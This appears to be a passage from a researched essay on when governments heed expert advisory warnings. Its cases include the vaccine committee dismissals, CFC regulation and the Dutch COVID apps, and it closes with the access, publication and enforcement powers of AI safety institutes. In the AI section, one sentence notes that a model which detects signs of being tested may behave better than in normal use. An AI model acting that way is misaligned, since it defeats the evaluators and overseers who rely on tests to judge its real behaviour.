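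Critics thought the dismissals were meant to secure obedience. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former adviser to the department predicted that the new committees would tell it what President Trump wanted to hear. *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs* quotes the Democratic congressman Bennie Thompson accusing the president of trying "to stack the CSRB [Cyber Safety Review Board] with loyalists".

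The memo supports the critics on one point, because it said that "future committee activities" would focus on the department's mission, so the department meant to keep committees of some kind. Replacing members saves little money, and the wording is more consistent with wanting to choose the members than with wanting to cut spending.

There is much less evidence that anyone wanted to punish this board or stop this inquiry. The memo covered every committee in the department and did not name the board. In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), a dismissed member said the review was at an early stage, so there were no findings to resent, and any criticism would most likely have been aimed at the phone companies. The incoming administration's allies did dislike the cyber agency that the board worked with, but they complained about censorship and elections,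 not telecoms.

The inquiry suffered whatever the motive was. The board had needed a few years to work out how to investigate, and Katie Moussouris, a former member, told Axios that successors would probably have to start from scratch. If the board would have warned about weaknesses in American phone networks, that warning is lost, just as it would be if nobody had consulted the board.

### The vaccine committee

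The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, on how Americans should use vaccines. Its advice has unusual legal force because insurers must cover recommended vaccines free of charge, but the CDC's director can refuse to adopt it. The medical groups that later sued the government relied on this point, according to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026).

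On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The case went to the federal judge Brian Murphy, whose *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes the events up to his ruling. IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) continues the account to the autumn.

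| Date | Decision | The committee's part |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2025 | Kennedy orders the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children | None |
| 9 June 2025 | Kennedy removes all 17 members, and names the first replacements two days later | None |
| June to December 2025 | The CDC drops flu vaccines containing the preservative thimerosal and weakens its advice on COVID vaccines and on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns | The new members voted for all three changes |
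| 5 January 2026 | The CDC cuts the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 | None |
| 16 March 2026 | Murphy suspends the January cut, the three votes and 13 appointments | It can no longer meet |
| June 2026 | A new charter narrows its role in recommending vaccines and emphasises alternatives | It has still not met |

In a press release, the health department said it had dismissed all 17 members of the committee because the public had lost trust in vaccine science and the committee had become a "rubber stamp" for industry (HHS, 2025). It also said that the previous administration had appointed all 17, 13 of them in 2024, and that the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028 without removing them. The groups that sued, led by the American Academy of Pediatrics, called these reasons a pretext for installing people who shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines.

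The charge about industry is the weakest of the official reasons. CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* noted that the press release did not describe any conflict of interest among the sitting members. The old committee also did not always favour wide use of vaccines. When it considered extending the HPV vaccine to adults aged 27 to 45, it found uncertain benefits and high costs, and left the choice to patients and their doctors.

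The complaint about the 2024 appointments is fairer. An outgoing government that fills most of a committee's seats in its last year limits the successor voters have just chosen. But by making the complaint, the administration also openly said that it wanted to control the majority. Kennedy could have waited, or let the CDC refuse recommendations and explain why. Replacing the members made refusals unnecessary, and the CDC adopted all three of the new committee's disputed votes.

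Murphy found that the government had skipped the rigorous screening it had used for decades. He counted at most six members with meaningful vaccine experience among the 15 on the committee in March 2026, and he called the new appointees "distinctly unqualified" for this work, though many were experts in other fields. He ruled on who joined the committee and how, and did not need to decide why Kennedy had removed their predecessors. The ruling is preliminary, and President Biden appointed Murphy.

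The January cut suggests that the department did not much want advice from any committee. Kennedy had chosen every member by then, and the CDC still changed the schedule without asking them. It relied on recommendations from the heads of three other health agencies, after the president ordered a fast comparison with other countries.

Here too, there is little evidence of retaliation for a particular piece of advice, because Kennedy didn't cite a vote that had provoked him. There is strong evidence that he replaced the members to get different advice, and some of it comes from his own department. Budget cuts can't explain the change, since the committee kept the same number of seats. A wish for new members can explain some of the appointments, but not why he removed everyone at once without the usual screening.

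The lawsuit stopped the new vaccine committee without restoring the old one. The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees, not against the suspension of the votes and the childhood schedule. At the hearing in October 2026, the government's lawyer argued that the committee could not meet because a court might block any new member too. The appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, said the order had not explained why blocking the appointees was justified. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that the committee had by then cancelled two meetings.

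Rochelle Walensky, a Harvard professor of medicine, described the practical consequences at a conference, saying that nobody was updating federal recommendations on seasonal respiratory vaccines or considering an extra early measles dose during the current outbreak. Medical societies have published their own guidance, which one of their leaders, Jason Goldman, called a "Band-Aid". The health department is taking nominations for new members until 31 December 2026.

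In August 2026, HHS began asking the public how it should classify vaccine recommendations. Its *Request for Information* (2026) includes a question about a presumption in favour of individual autonomy and religious freedom. An elected government has a good claim to decide that question, but it could have done so in 2025 and kept the old committee to estimate the vaccines' effects.

### Advice shaped in advance

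A government can steer an advisory body by rewriting its charter, without removing any members. CIDRAP's *After revising charter, HHS seeks nominees for its National Vaccine Advisory Committee* reports that the department rewrote the charter of a second vaccine committee to urge members to consider alternatives to vaccination, such as a healthy lifestyle. Future members may give honest answers, but to questions that somebody else has chosen. The British government similarly limited what the Huawei board could advise on when it kept commercial decisions out of the board's remit.

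Self-censorship by members is much harder to detect. Proving it would take a record of what they thought as well as what they wrote, and such records are rare. Even a gap between the two may have an innocent cause. The reactor committee's 1956 letter, for example, hid wide differences of opinion, but this looks like ordinary compromise rather than fear of the commission.

The cyber board's former members said little in public about their dismissal, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. They may have felt bound by confidentiality or had employers that sell to the government, and the invitation to reapply gave them another reason not to complain. This doesn't show that they would have watered down a report.

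The history of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) shows that caution does not always protect an advisory body. Its governing board had members from both parties and both houses, and its reports usually set out options for Congress. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, OTA's response to its early critics shaped its later history and still restricted it when the threat returned in 1995. Congress closed it that year despite its powerful supporters in both parties.

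### What resigning achieves

Resignation is the only sanction that advisers control. It can publicize a disagreement that the decision-maker would rather keep private. The resignations over Axon's drone and over aducanumab both did this, but only Axon then changed course.

Advisers who resign in protest lose their seat and whatever influence goes with it, and the decision-maker usually picks the replacement. If the vaccine committee's members had resigned in May 2025, when Kennedy changed the COVID recommendations without consulting them, they would have given him the majority he took two weeks later. Sometimes the loss is small. Chris Krebs, whom President Trump had fired as head of the government's cyber agency in his first term, resigned from the cyber board on 18 January 2025, according to Gizmodo, giving up two days of membership.

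People who stay can disclose as much as people who resign. Thomas Murray, the commissioner who disclosed the reactor committee's doubts in 1956, kept his seat and his vote. In the vaccine committee's case, the medical groups' lawsuit achieved more than any resignation could have, because it won a suspension of the new schedule and the three votes. The groups could sue because American law requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced. No such law covered Axon's board, so its members could only stay and object or leave.

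## What predicted whether a warning was heeded

The cases so far suggest several things that might help a warning get heeded: an early hearing, a specific remedy, a low cost, publication, a duty to reply, a powerful ally and a recent accident. Single cases can't show which of these matter, because several usually change at once. Some economists have reduced this problem by comparing many similar decisions or running experiments on officials. This let them measure effects that case histories can only suggest, though they studied letters and welfare programmes rather than dangerous technologies.

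### Letters in 30 American cities

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 experiments that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes to official letters and emails. In one trial, a city sent some people its usual notice about an unpaid traffic fine and others a simpler version, then compared how many paid within three months. From March 2021 the researchers asked every department whether it had kept using the new version.

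The cities were in an unusually good position to follow the evidence. The changes were cheap, city staff had helped design them, and the cities had dealt with any political objections before the trials. Even so, they adopted the new version after only 20 of the 73 trials (27%).

| Comparison between trials | Adoption rates |
|---|---|
| City already sent a letter of this kind / letter was new | 67% / 12% |
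| City employee who worked on the trial still there / gone | 33% / 19% |
| Larger city / smaller city | 32% / 22% |
| Effect in the top third / in the bottom third | 38% / 17% |
| Result positive and statistically significant / negative | 30% / 25% |

The gap between existing and new letters was by far the largest and clearest, at 55 percentage points. Academics and staff of similar units had forecast a gap of 11 points. They also expected the strength of the evidence to matter more than it did.

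DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inertia. An existing letter already has someone whose job is to send it, so changing the text is easy. A new letter goes out again only if somebody decides to send it, and when cities dropped a new letter, they sent nothing. Printing costs don't explain the gap, because it was similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. Differences in how well cities are run don't explain it either, since it also appears between trials within the same city. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, the employees put priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

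Advisers who issue a warning usually want a government to stop or change something, so inertia can work against them. A system that is already running tends to continue, as in the Netherlands, where investigators linked files for years before the SyRI law. Inertia should favour the advisers if the system hasn't launched, but a minister's promise can lead staff to start work on the launch before the advice arrives.

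### What officials do with new information

Evidence does change some decisions. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at a 2016 convention, where a random 881 of 1,818 Brazilian mayors were invited to a 45-minute talk on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending such letters. Attending the talk raised the likelihood by ten percentage points, but only 38% of the invited mayors came, so an invitation raised it by about four points on average.

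Mayors who could not stand for re-election were as likely to adopt the letters as those who could, so they probably weren't doing it to win votes. But the policy was cheap and simple. The researchers also acknowledge that the talk may just have reminded mayors about unpaid taxes, or that a plain recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and found a larger effect in places that already sent taxpayers some kind of message, though they note that another model could explain this. Together, the two studies suggest that information works best where acting on it takes very little money or effort.

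Warnings also have to overcome what officials already believe. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs*, tested this on people at workshops run by two development banks, including civil servants from ministries, the banks' own staff and researchers. Participants estimated how well a programme would work and how sure they were, saw new results, and estimated again. The standard rule for combining an old estimate with new evidence is

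new estimate = old estimate + k × (evidence − old estimate)

where k is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of its variance and the variance of the evidence. Somebody who is very sure has a small variance, and so a small k.

Suppose the minister in the driverless-bus example believes the buses will prevent ten serious accidents a year, and the engineers estimate none. If both estimates have a standard deviation of 2, then k is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5, and she should revise her estimate to five. If she is surer, with a standard deviation of 1, k is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and she should still expect the buses to prevent eight. She has followed the rule correctly in both cases, so we should judge her on whether she had good grounds for being so sure.

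The civil servants in the study seem to have had weak grounds for their beliefs. They expected larger benefits than the researchers did and were more certain of them, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. All groups also changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to how precise the results were. Vivalt and Coville calculate that these two biases could leave people expecting almost 10% more from a programme than they should under the rule, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow.

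A warning is bad news about a plan, so a preference for good news would weaken it, but the evidence for this bias is mixed. In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, Hjort and colleagues found no difference between reactions to good and bad news, although about a quarter of the officials didn't change their estimates at all. Vivalt and Coville's participants paid more attention to precision when they saw the number of people studied instead of a confidence interval, and advisers could easily present their evidence the same way.

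### A commission that was often early

These experiments test for a response within a few years. Susan Owens, a Cambridge geographer, studied Britain's Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which worked from 1970 until the government abolished it in 2011. Its members came from many disciplines, worked part time and usually chose what to study.

In 1974 a minister asked the commission for an urgent review of air pollution control. The commission asked the government to wait for the review before moving the Alkali Inspectorate, which policed factory emissions, from the environment department to a new workplace safety body. The government moved it anyway. The commission reported in January 1976 and recommended bringing the inspectorate back and putting air, water and land pollution from difficult factories under one authority. The government replied in December 1982. Lord Ashby, the commission's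 first chairman, told the House of Lords that ministers had called the logic of the argument "unassailable" but refused to create the authority (Hansard, 1983).

The government could reply faster when it wanted to. According to a list in Hansard, it answered the commission's September 1976 report on nuclear power in 1977. Lord Flowers, who had chaired the commission when it wrote both reports, suspected that local and national bodies did not want to give up powers to each other. He predicted that the single inspectorate might still be created. By the late 1980s Britain had one, and a government paper in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation described new plans as going "some considerable way" towards the 1976 idea. Lawton, Owens and Eddy (2006) wrote in *The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution* that the system then in force was essentially the one the commission had proposed.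 The recommendation would therefore have counted as refused in 1983 but as a success in 2006.

In April 1983 the same commission recommended removing lead from petrol, and the environment department accepted the advice immediately. According to a campaigner's account in The Spectator (1989), the decision took 30 minutes, after ministers and the oil, car and lead industries had resisted the change for 15 months. The lead report followed a public campaign and recommended one change to one product, whereas the 1976 report recommended that departments and local authorities give up responsibilities.

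By 2006 the government had replied to all but two of the commission's reports, one on transport (1994) and one on aircraft (2002). Lawton and colleagues point out that both concerned how people live rather than how factories operate, and that governments of any party find it hard to change how people live. The government did adopt the commission's proposal to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 60% by 2050, but ministers risked little by accepting a goal half a century away.

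Owens, in *Knowledge, Policy, and Expertise*, concludes that governments may accept advice gratefully, use it strategically, absorb it in diffuse ways or ignore it. In an abstract reprinted on a legal history blog (*Experts and environmental law*, 2013), she credits the commission's influence to its mix of disciplines, its autonomy, its contacts and its long life. Owens was a member from 1998 to 2008, which gave her unusual access but also a reason to think well of it. Her conclusions are cautious, though, and Fisher, reviewing the book in *The Enigma of Expertise*, admits to being puzzled at first that it offered no single lesson. It is also hard to know which of the commission's ideas would have been adopted without it.

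Slow influence of this kind is more useful for general policy than for warnings. A government that adopts a better system of pollution control more than a decade late still benefits from it, but a warning heeded a decade late doesn't help the people harmed in the meantime.

### CFCs in spray cans

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed any such loss.

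The US government waited for advice from the National Academy of Sciences, which reported in September 1976. Its experts estimated that continued CFC releases at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone, with a range from 2% to 20%. They expected some regulation to be necessary but advised taking up to two years to reduce the uncertainty. Regulators moved faster than their advisers had asked. They started work on a ban within weeks and prohibited CFCs in nearly all spray cans in March 1978.

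Cheap substitutes made it possible to act on the warning about CFCs in aerosol sprays. Manufacturers could use other propellants such as butane and propane, which were flammable but cost less, or sell deodorant as a stick. S. C. Johnson, which made household sprays, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon passed the first state ban that year. The precaution cost so little that even a modest probability of harm justified it.

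The ban left out refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents, where CFCs had no equally cheap substitute. The chemicals and the science were the same, but regulators did much less about these uses, which grew. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. The next year DuPont, the largest producer, said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The Antarctic discovery no doubt helped, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the thinning.

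Substitutes don't fully explain why some warnings were heeded. European companies had the same alternatives as American ones, yet in 1980 the European Community required only a 30% cut in the use of CFCs in spray cans. American consumers had worried more about the issue, and some US states were already legislating.

### The Dutch coronavirus apps

On 7 April 2020 the Dutch health minister, Hugo de Jonge, announced plans for a phone app to warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. The Dutch Ministry of Health's *Gelopen proces ten aanzien van tracking en tracing apps* reports that the ministry passed 63 of 176 app proposals to teams of experts, who chose eight for a public test over the weekend of 18 and 19 April. One developer withdrew.

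The remaining seven presented their apps to experts on a live stream. The accounting firm KPMG tested the code of six and found none ready for use. The state's lawyers could not establish that any met all the requirements of privacy law. The event ended on Sunday with the conclusion that none was good enough in every respect, especially on privacy and security.

The data protection authority said on Monday that it had too little information to judge the apps, though it did not reject them. According to Computable, a Dutch trade magazine, the authority said the ministry had not specified who would be responsible for the data, which other measures the app would support, or why less intrusive alternatives would not do. Some developers had described only what users would see, not how the system worked behind the screen. The authority's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, also worried that shops, schools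 or employers might turn away people without the app.

De Jonge dropped all seven apps and appointed a new team, according to The Irish Times' *Netherlands abandons initial plan to develop Covid-19 tracing app*. The data protection authority deserves only part of the credit, since the public test had reached its conclusion a day earlier. But the authority was in a strong position. It could prohibit an app that broke privacy law, although the cabinet could respond with a new law, according to Security Management's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens toetst opzet zeven corona-apps*. A motion by 11 members of parliament, Jetten, Heerma and colleagues (2020), asked the government to involve the authority. One of them was Lodewijk Asscher, who as minister had refused its main request on SyRI. De Jonge had also not yet chosen any of the seven apps, so dropping them caused him some delay and embarrassment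 but did not mean abandoning a finished product.

By August the ministry had its own app, CoronaMelder, with a trial due on 17 August and a national launch on 1 September. In June the authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2020), had advised against proceeding with the draft law behind the app unless the government met its objections. On 6 August it advised against starting the app at all. The state's law firm, Pels Rijcken, told the minister in its *Juridische analyse* (2020) that the authority's technical suggestions had been extremely helpful, and noted that he had already adopted some of them. But it disputed one of the main legal objections, that users' consent was not a sufficient basis for processing their health data, and pointed out that Germany, Ireland and Britain relied on consent for similar apps. It also argued that the authority had paid little attention to the urgency of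 the pandemic.

The firm was writing for its client, but these arguments are reasonable. The authority also got some of what it wanted, because Parliament passed a temporary law on the app that banned anyone from making its use compulsory. The app went live nationally in October. The same authority and minister produced two different outcomes within six months. The clearest difference between the two cases is that by August the ministry had its own app and a launch date.

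### Twenty-three warnings compared

The table covers the new warnings and those from earlier sections whose records are detailed enough. A specific remedy means the advisers named a change that would have left most of the plan or product intact. Cost includes money, delay and embarrassment for whoever had to change course. An ally means the advisers, or someone on their side, could have stopped the plan. An accident includes any sudden evidence of harm, such as an outbreak. A question mark means the record is unclear.

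| Warning | Before commitment | Specific remedy | Cost | Public at the time | Duty to reply | Ally able to block | Recent accident | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI's forerunner | No | Yes | Low | ? | No | Yes | No | Adopted |
| Piqua reactor, 1959 | Yes | Yes | Medium | Yes | No | ? | No | Adopted |
| CFCs in US spray cans, 1976 | No | Yes | Low | Yes | No | Yes | No | Adopted |
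| Lead in petrol, 1983 | No | Yes | Medium | Yes | No | ? | No | Adopted |
| BSE: destroy sick cattle | No | Yes | Medium | ? | No | No | Yes | Adopted |
| Pembrolizumab | Yes | Yes | Medium | Yes | No | No | No | Adopted |
| Grand Gulf reactor site | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Adopted |
| NuScale reactor, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Medium | Yes | Yes | ? | No | Adopted |
| Dutch apps, April 2020 | Yes | In part | Low | Yes | No | Yes | No | Adopted |
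| Detroit reactor, 1956 | No | No | High | In part | No | No | Yes | Partly adopted |
| SyRI law, 2012–14 | No | Yes | High | In part | Yes | No | No | Minor points adopted |
| CoronaMelder, August 2020 | No | Yes | Medium | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly adopted |
| Automatic train control | No | Yes | High | Yes | Yes | From 2008 | Yes | Adopted after 39 years |
| CFCs in other uses, 1976 | No | No | High | Yes | No | ? | From 1985 | Adopted after 11 years |
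| Huawei equipment, 2018 | No | No | High | Yes | No | From 2020 | No | Ban after two years |
| BSE caveat, 1989 | No | No | High | Yes | No | No | Yes | Caveat lost |
| Robodebt, 2014 | Yes | Yes | High | No | No | No | No | Cabinet not told |
| Selinexor and olaparib | Yes | Yes | Medium | Yes | No | No | No | Overridden |
| Aducanumab | Yes | No | Medium | Yes | No | No | No | Overridden |
| Dutch partnerships law | No | ? | High | Yes | Yes | No | No | Overridden |
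| ADS-B In | No | Yes | High | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Still open in 2026 |
| Axon's drones | Yes | No | Low | No | No | No | Yes | Overridden, then paused |
| OpenAI's adult mode | No | No | Medium | No | No | From March 2026 | Alleged | Overridden, then shelved |

Cost best separates the warnings that decision-makers adopted promptly from the rest. None of the nine adopted promptly had a high cost, compared with nine of the other 14. A specific remedy also helps, since eight of the nine had one, compared with six of the 14. The two factors together predict prompt adoption better than either alone. Decision-makers promptly adopted eight of the ten warnings that had a specific remedy at a low or medium cost. The exceptions are CoronaMelder and the row for selinexor and olaparib.

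Those two cancer drugs have the same entries as pembrolizumab, so the columns can't explain why the FDA waited for further trial results on pembrolizumab but not on them. For selinexor, a likely reason is that its patients had run out of other treatments, while the pembrolizumab decision concerned early breast cancer, which doctors could already treat.

Early warnings succeeded more often than late ones, but the difference was smaller than Collingridge's argument would suggest. Five of the nine successful warnings came before any commitment, compared with four of the 14 others. The four late warnings that succeeded concerned spray cans, petrol, cattle and a file-linking system, all of which could continue with one part changed. Commitment seems to matter most when the warning is about the whole plan.

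At least four of the nine successful warnings had a powerful ally from the start. Of the other warnings, only the one about CoronaMelder clearly did, and in that case the government could change the law. For train control, Huawei and OpenAI, a powerful enough ally appeared later, and the decision changed soon afterwards. But the ally didn't always act because of the warning. The United States, for example, restricted Huawei for its own reasons.

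Publishing a warning made little difference, as governments ignored many public ones. But all three completely private warnings failed at first, and Axon and OpenAI retreated soon after the objections became public. Whether the recipient had a duty to reply did not predict success, since such a duty existed in two of the nine successful cases and four of the others.

Only one of the nine warnings that succeeded followed an accident, compared with seven of the others, counting the deaths that lawsuits blame on ChatGPT. This is mostly because of timing. A warning that people heed promptly leaves less time for an accident, and accident investigators usually warn only after one. Train control is a fairer test of whether accidents help, because the warning stayed much the same while accidents accumulated. Congress acted within weeks of the Chatsworth collision, but earlier collisions had not led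 it to act. An accident or attack can also help a plan that the advisers oppose, as the Uvalde shooting helped Axon's plan for drones.

### How far to trust the comparison

Twenty-three rows are too few to separate the effects of seven factors, and a combination chosen after looking at the results will fit those results better than it fits new cases. The rows also aren't independent. Five involve the Dutch data protection authority and four involve the American reactor committee, so the habits of two institutions account for much of the pattern.

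Most of these cases are also on record because something went wrong or because somebody wanted to show that an advisory body was useful. Historians rarely study warnings that a minister quietly accepted, and warnings that nobody asked for leave no text to code. The nine prompt successes out of 23 therefore can't be used to estimate how often warnings are accepted.

The cost column is the least reliable, because anyone filling it in knows the outcome and is prone to hindsight bias. Oil, car and lead companies fought the change in petrol for 15 months, and if the government had refused the commission's advice, "high" would have seemed the obvious entry. Changing that entry to "high" would still leave eight of the nine successes with a lower cost rating, but several other entries are about as debatable.

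A stronger test would have people who don't know the outcomes rate the cost and the remedy for every warning that one body issued over a fixed period. The NTSB's public database could support such a study for transport because it holds both the recommendations and the replies, but the raters would have to see only the recommendations.

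## What AI safety institutes can see, publish and require

Most of the bodies described so far could do their work from documents. A data protection authority reads a draft law, and a drug committee reads trial results that the manufacturer has to submit. An AI safety institute needs to test the model itself, because a written description doesn't reveal everything a model can do. Before release, only the developer has the model, so the institute depends on the developer for access.

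Ten countries have followed Britain in setting up an AI safety institute. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. The European Union has a scientific panel of independent experts who advise its AI Office.

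| Body, December 2026 | Access to models | Publication | What it can require | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary, interrupted in autumn 2026 | Publishes research and some findings | Nothing | British ministers |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Voluntary, agreed with five developers | No public reports on models since June | Nothing | Commerce Department, and informally the White House |
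| EU scientific panel | Through the AI Office, which can demand it | Sends its alerts to the AI Office | Nothing itself, but the Commission can fine developers | European Commission |

### Getting access

The British institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Relying on companies' goodwill worked well for almost three years, and the institute's tests of unreleased models uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them.

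*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cybersecurity policy. A senior official said that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. This concern is reasonable, because a model that finds software flaws helps attackers as much as defenders, and defenders need time to repair their systems first. But the official also gave a simpler reason, "because they're American companies", which has nothing to do with whether British testers could keep a model safe.

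Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day the British government announced that the institute was testing the latest models, after work with the developers and the US government (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

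Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic was already holding back its model before the first report, so the interruption was probably longer.

The American centre also relies on agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, and it renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements allow the government to test models before and after release and to do related research.

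A few weeks later Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary review. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says companies may give the government a model up to 30 days before its wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Because 30 days is the maximum, a company that hands over a model three days before release still counts as taking part in the review.

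The length of the review affects what testers can find. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks and testers can check 100 tasks a day, they have a 59% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 90 days, but only a 26% chance in 30 days. More staff and computers would help, but some failures appear only in long or unusual tasks that nobody thought to try. Even with unlimited access, testers may be misled because a model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in normal use.

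The order of the tests matters too. If the US government insisted on going first and used all 30 days, and the developer released the model on schedule, the British institute would get it on the same day as the public. The institute could still find problems, but customers would already be using the model.

### Publishing the results

In June 2026 Trump administration officials told the American centre to stop publishing reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Gizmodo summarises. The officials called this a pause while the government put the executive order into effect. The centre was to keep testing and share its results inside the government.

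The Journal linked the decision to fears that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report on how well a model breaks into networks would show criminals which model to use and how far they could get with it. Companies might also show the centre less if they expected it to publish what it saw. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission made a similar argument in 1956 for keeping their reactor committee's letters private.

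ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Congress began asking in August why the centre's reports had stopped. The AP contrasts AI with cars, which the federal safety agency crash-tests, publishing the data and setting national standards. A hospital choosing an AI model, by contrast, can no longer look up what the government found.

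The security argument justifies keeping some test results secret, but the order covered all of the centre's public reports on its model reviews. Congress kept less secret for reactors in 1957, when it required the committee's reports to be public except for classified material. The centre could similarly publish its conclusions and withhold the methods and examples that would help an attacker.

The pause has also lasted longer than its stated reason suggested. The White House finished its framework for voluntary testing in August, but the centre was still not publishing by November. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not released the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's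 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The case for secrecy is probably weaker for the framework, since developers must already know its terms and a testing procedure need not reveal what any model can do.

The Office of the National Cyber Director was involved in all three decisions. Its head, Sean Cairncross, was one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing. The office also asked the companies to hold models back from Britain and wrote the letter refusing the documents. An office responsible for cybersecurity will naturally worry more about leaks than about an uninformed public, which makes its decisions easier to understand. But its involvement gave one part of the White House a large say in what outsiders could learn about AI testing.

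Britain's institute faces no such ban. It publishes research on advanced models, and other countries' institutes use its testing software. But it learns about unreleased models from companies that could refuse to share the next one. The institute therefore has a reason to word its findings carefully, much as the engineers in the driverless-bus example had a reason to spare a minister who could abolish their committee. Such caution is hard to detect from outside, and nothing on record shows that it has happened.

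### Requiring a change

Neither the British nor the American institute can delay a release. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no law to enforce this.

In September British ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that detailed rules and a consultation with industry will follow.

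Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly. She says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under the bill if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model. She objects that the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, which left Parliament only one real chance to debate it.

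Smith also warns that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could lose early access to them if its rules annoy developers. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Those delays can't show what a testing power would do, because Britain didn't have one when they happened. But Britain does depend on foreign models, and a company that makes most of its money elsewhere might skip the British market rather than submit to a test it disliked. The powers Smith describes would belong to the government, so the institute would still need a minister willing to use them. In mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described access to models as a matter of goodwill.

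American policy also depends on companies' consent. In September Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the AP found that the administration had not said how it would check compliance. He then set up a Super Intelligence Force led by four officials. On 9 October the force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that didn't report one.

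The White House AI task force may give companies even more influence. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may allow industry leaders to set up their own body for safety and security standards. This body would know the technology well and could probably write standards faster than a government department. But the companies writing the standards would also have to pay to meet strict ones.

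The European Union has the strongest powers. Under Article 90 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The European Commission, to which the Office belongs, may then demand documents and evaluate the model, if necessary by examining its source code. It can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

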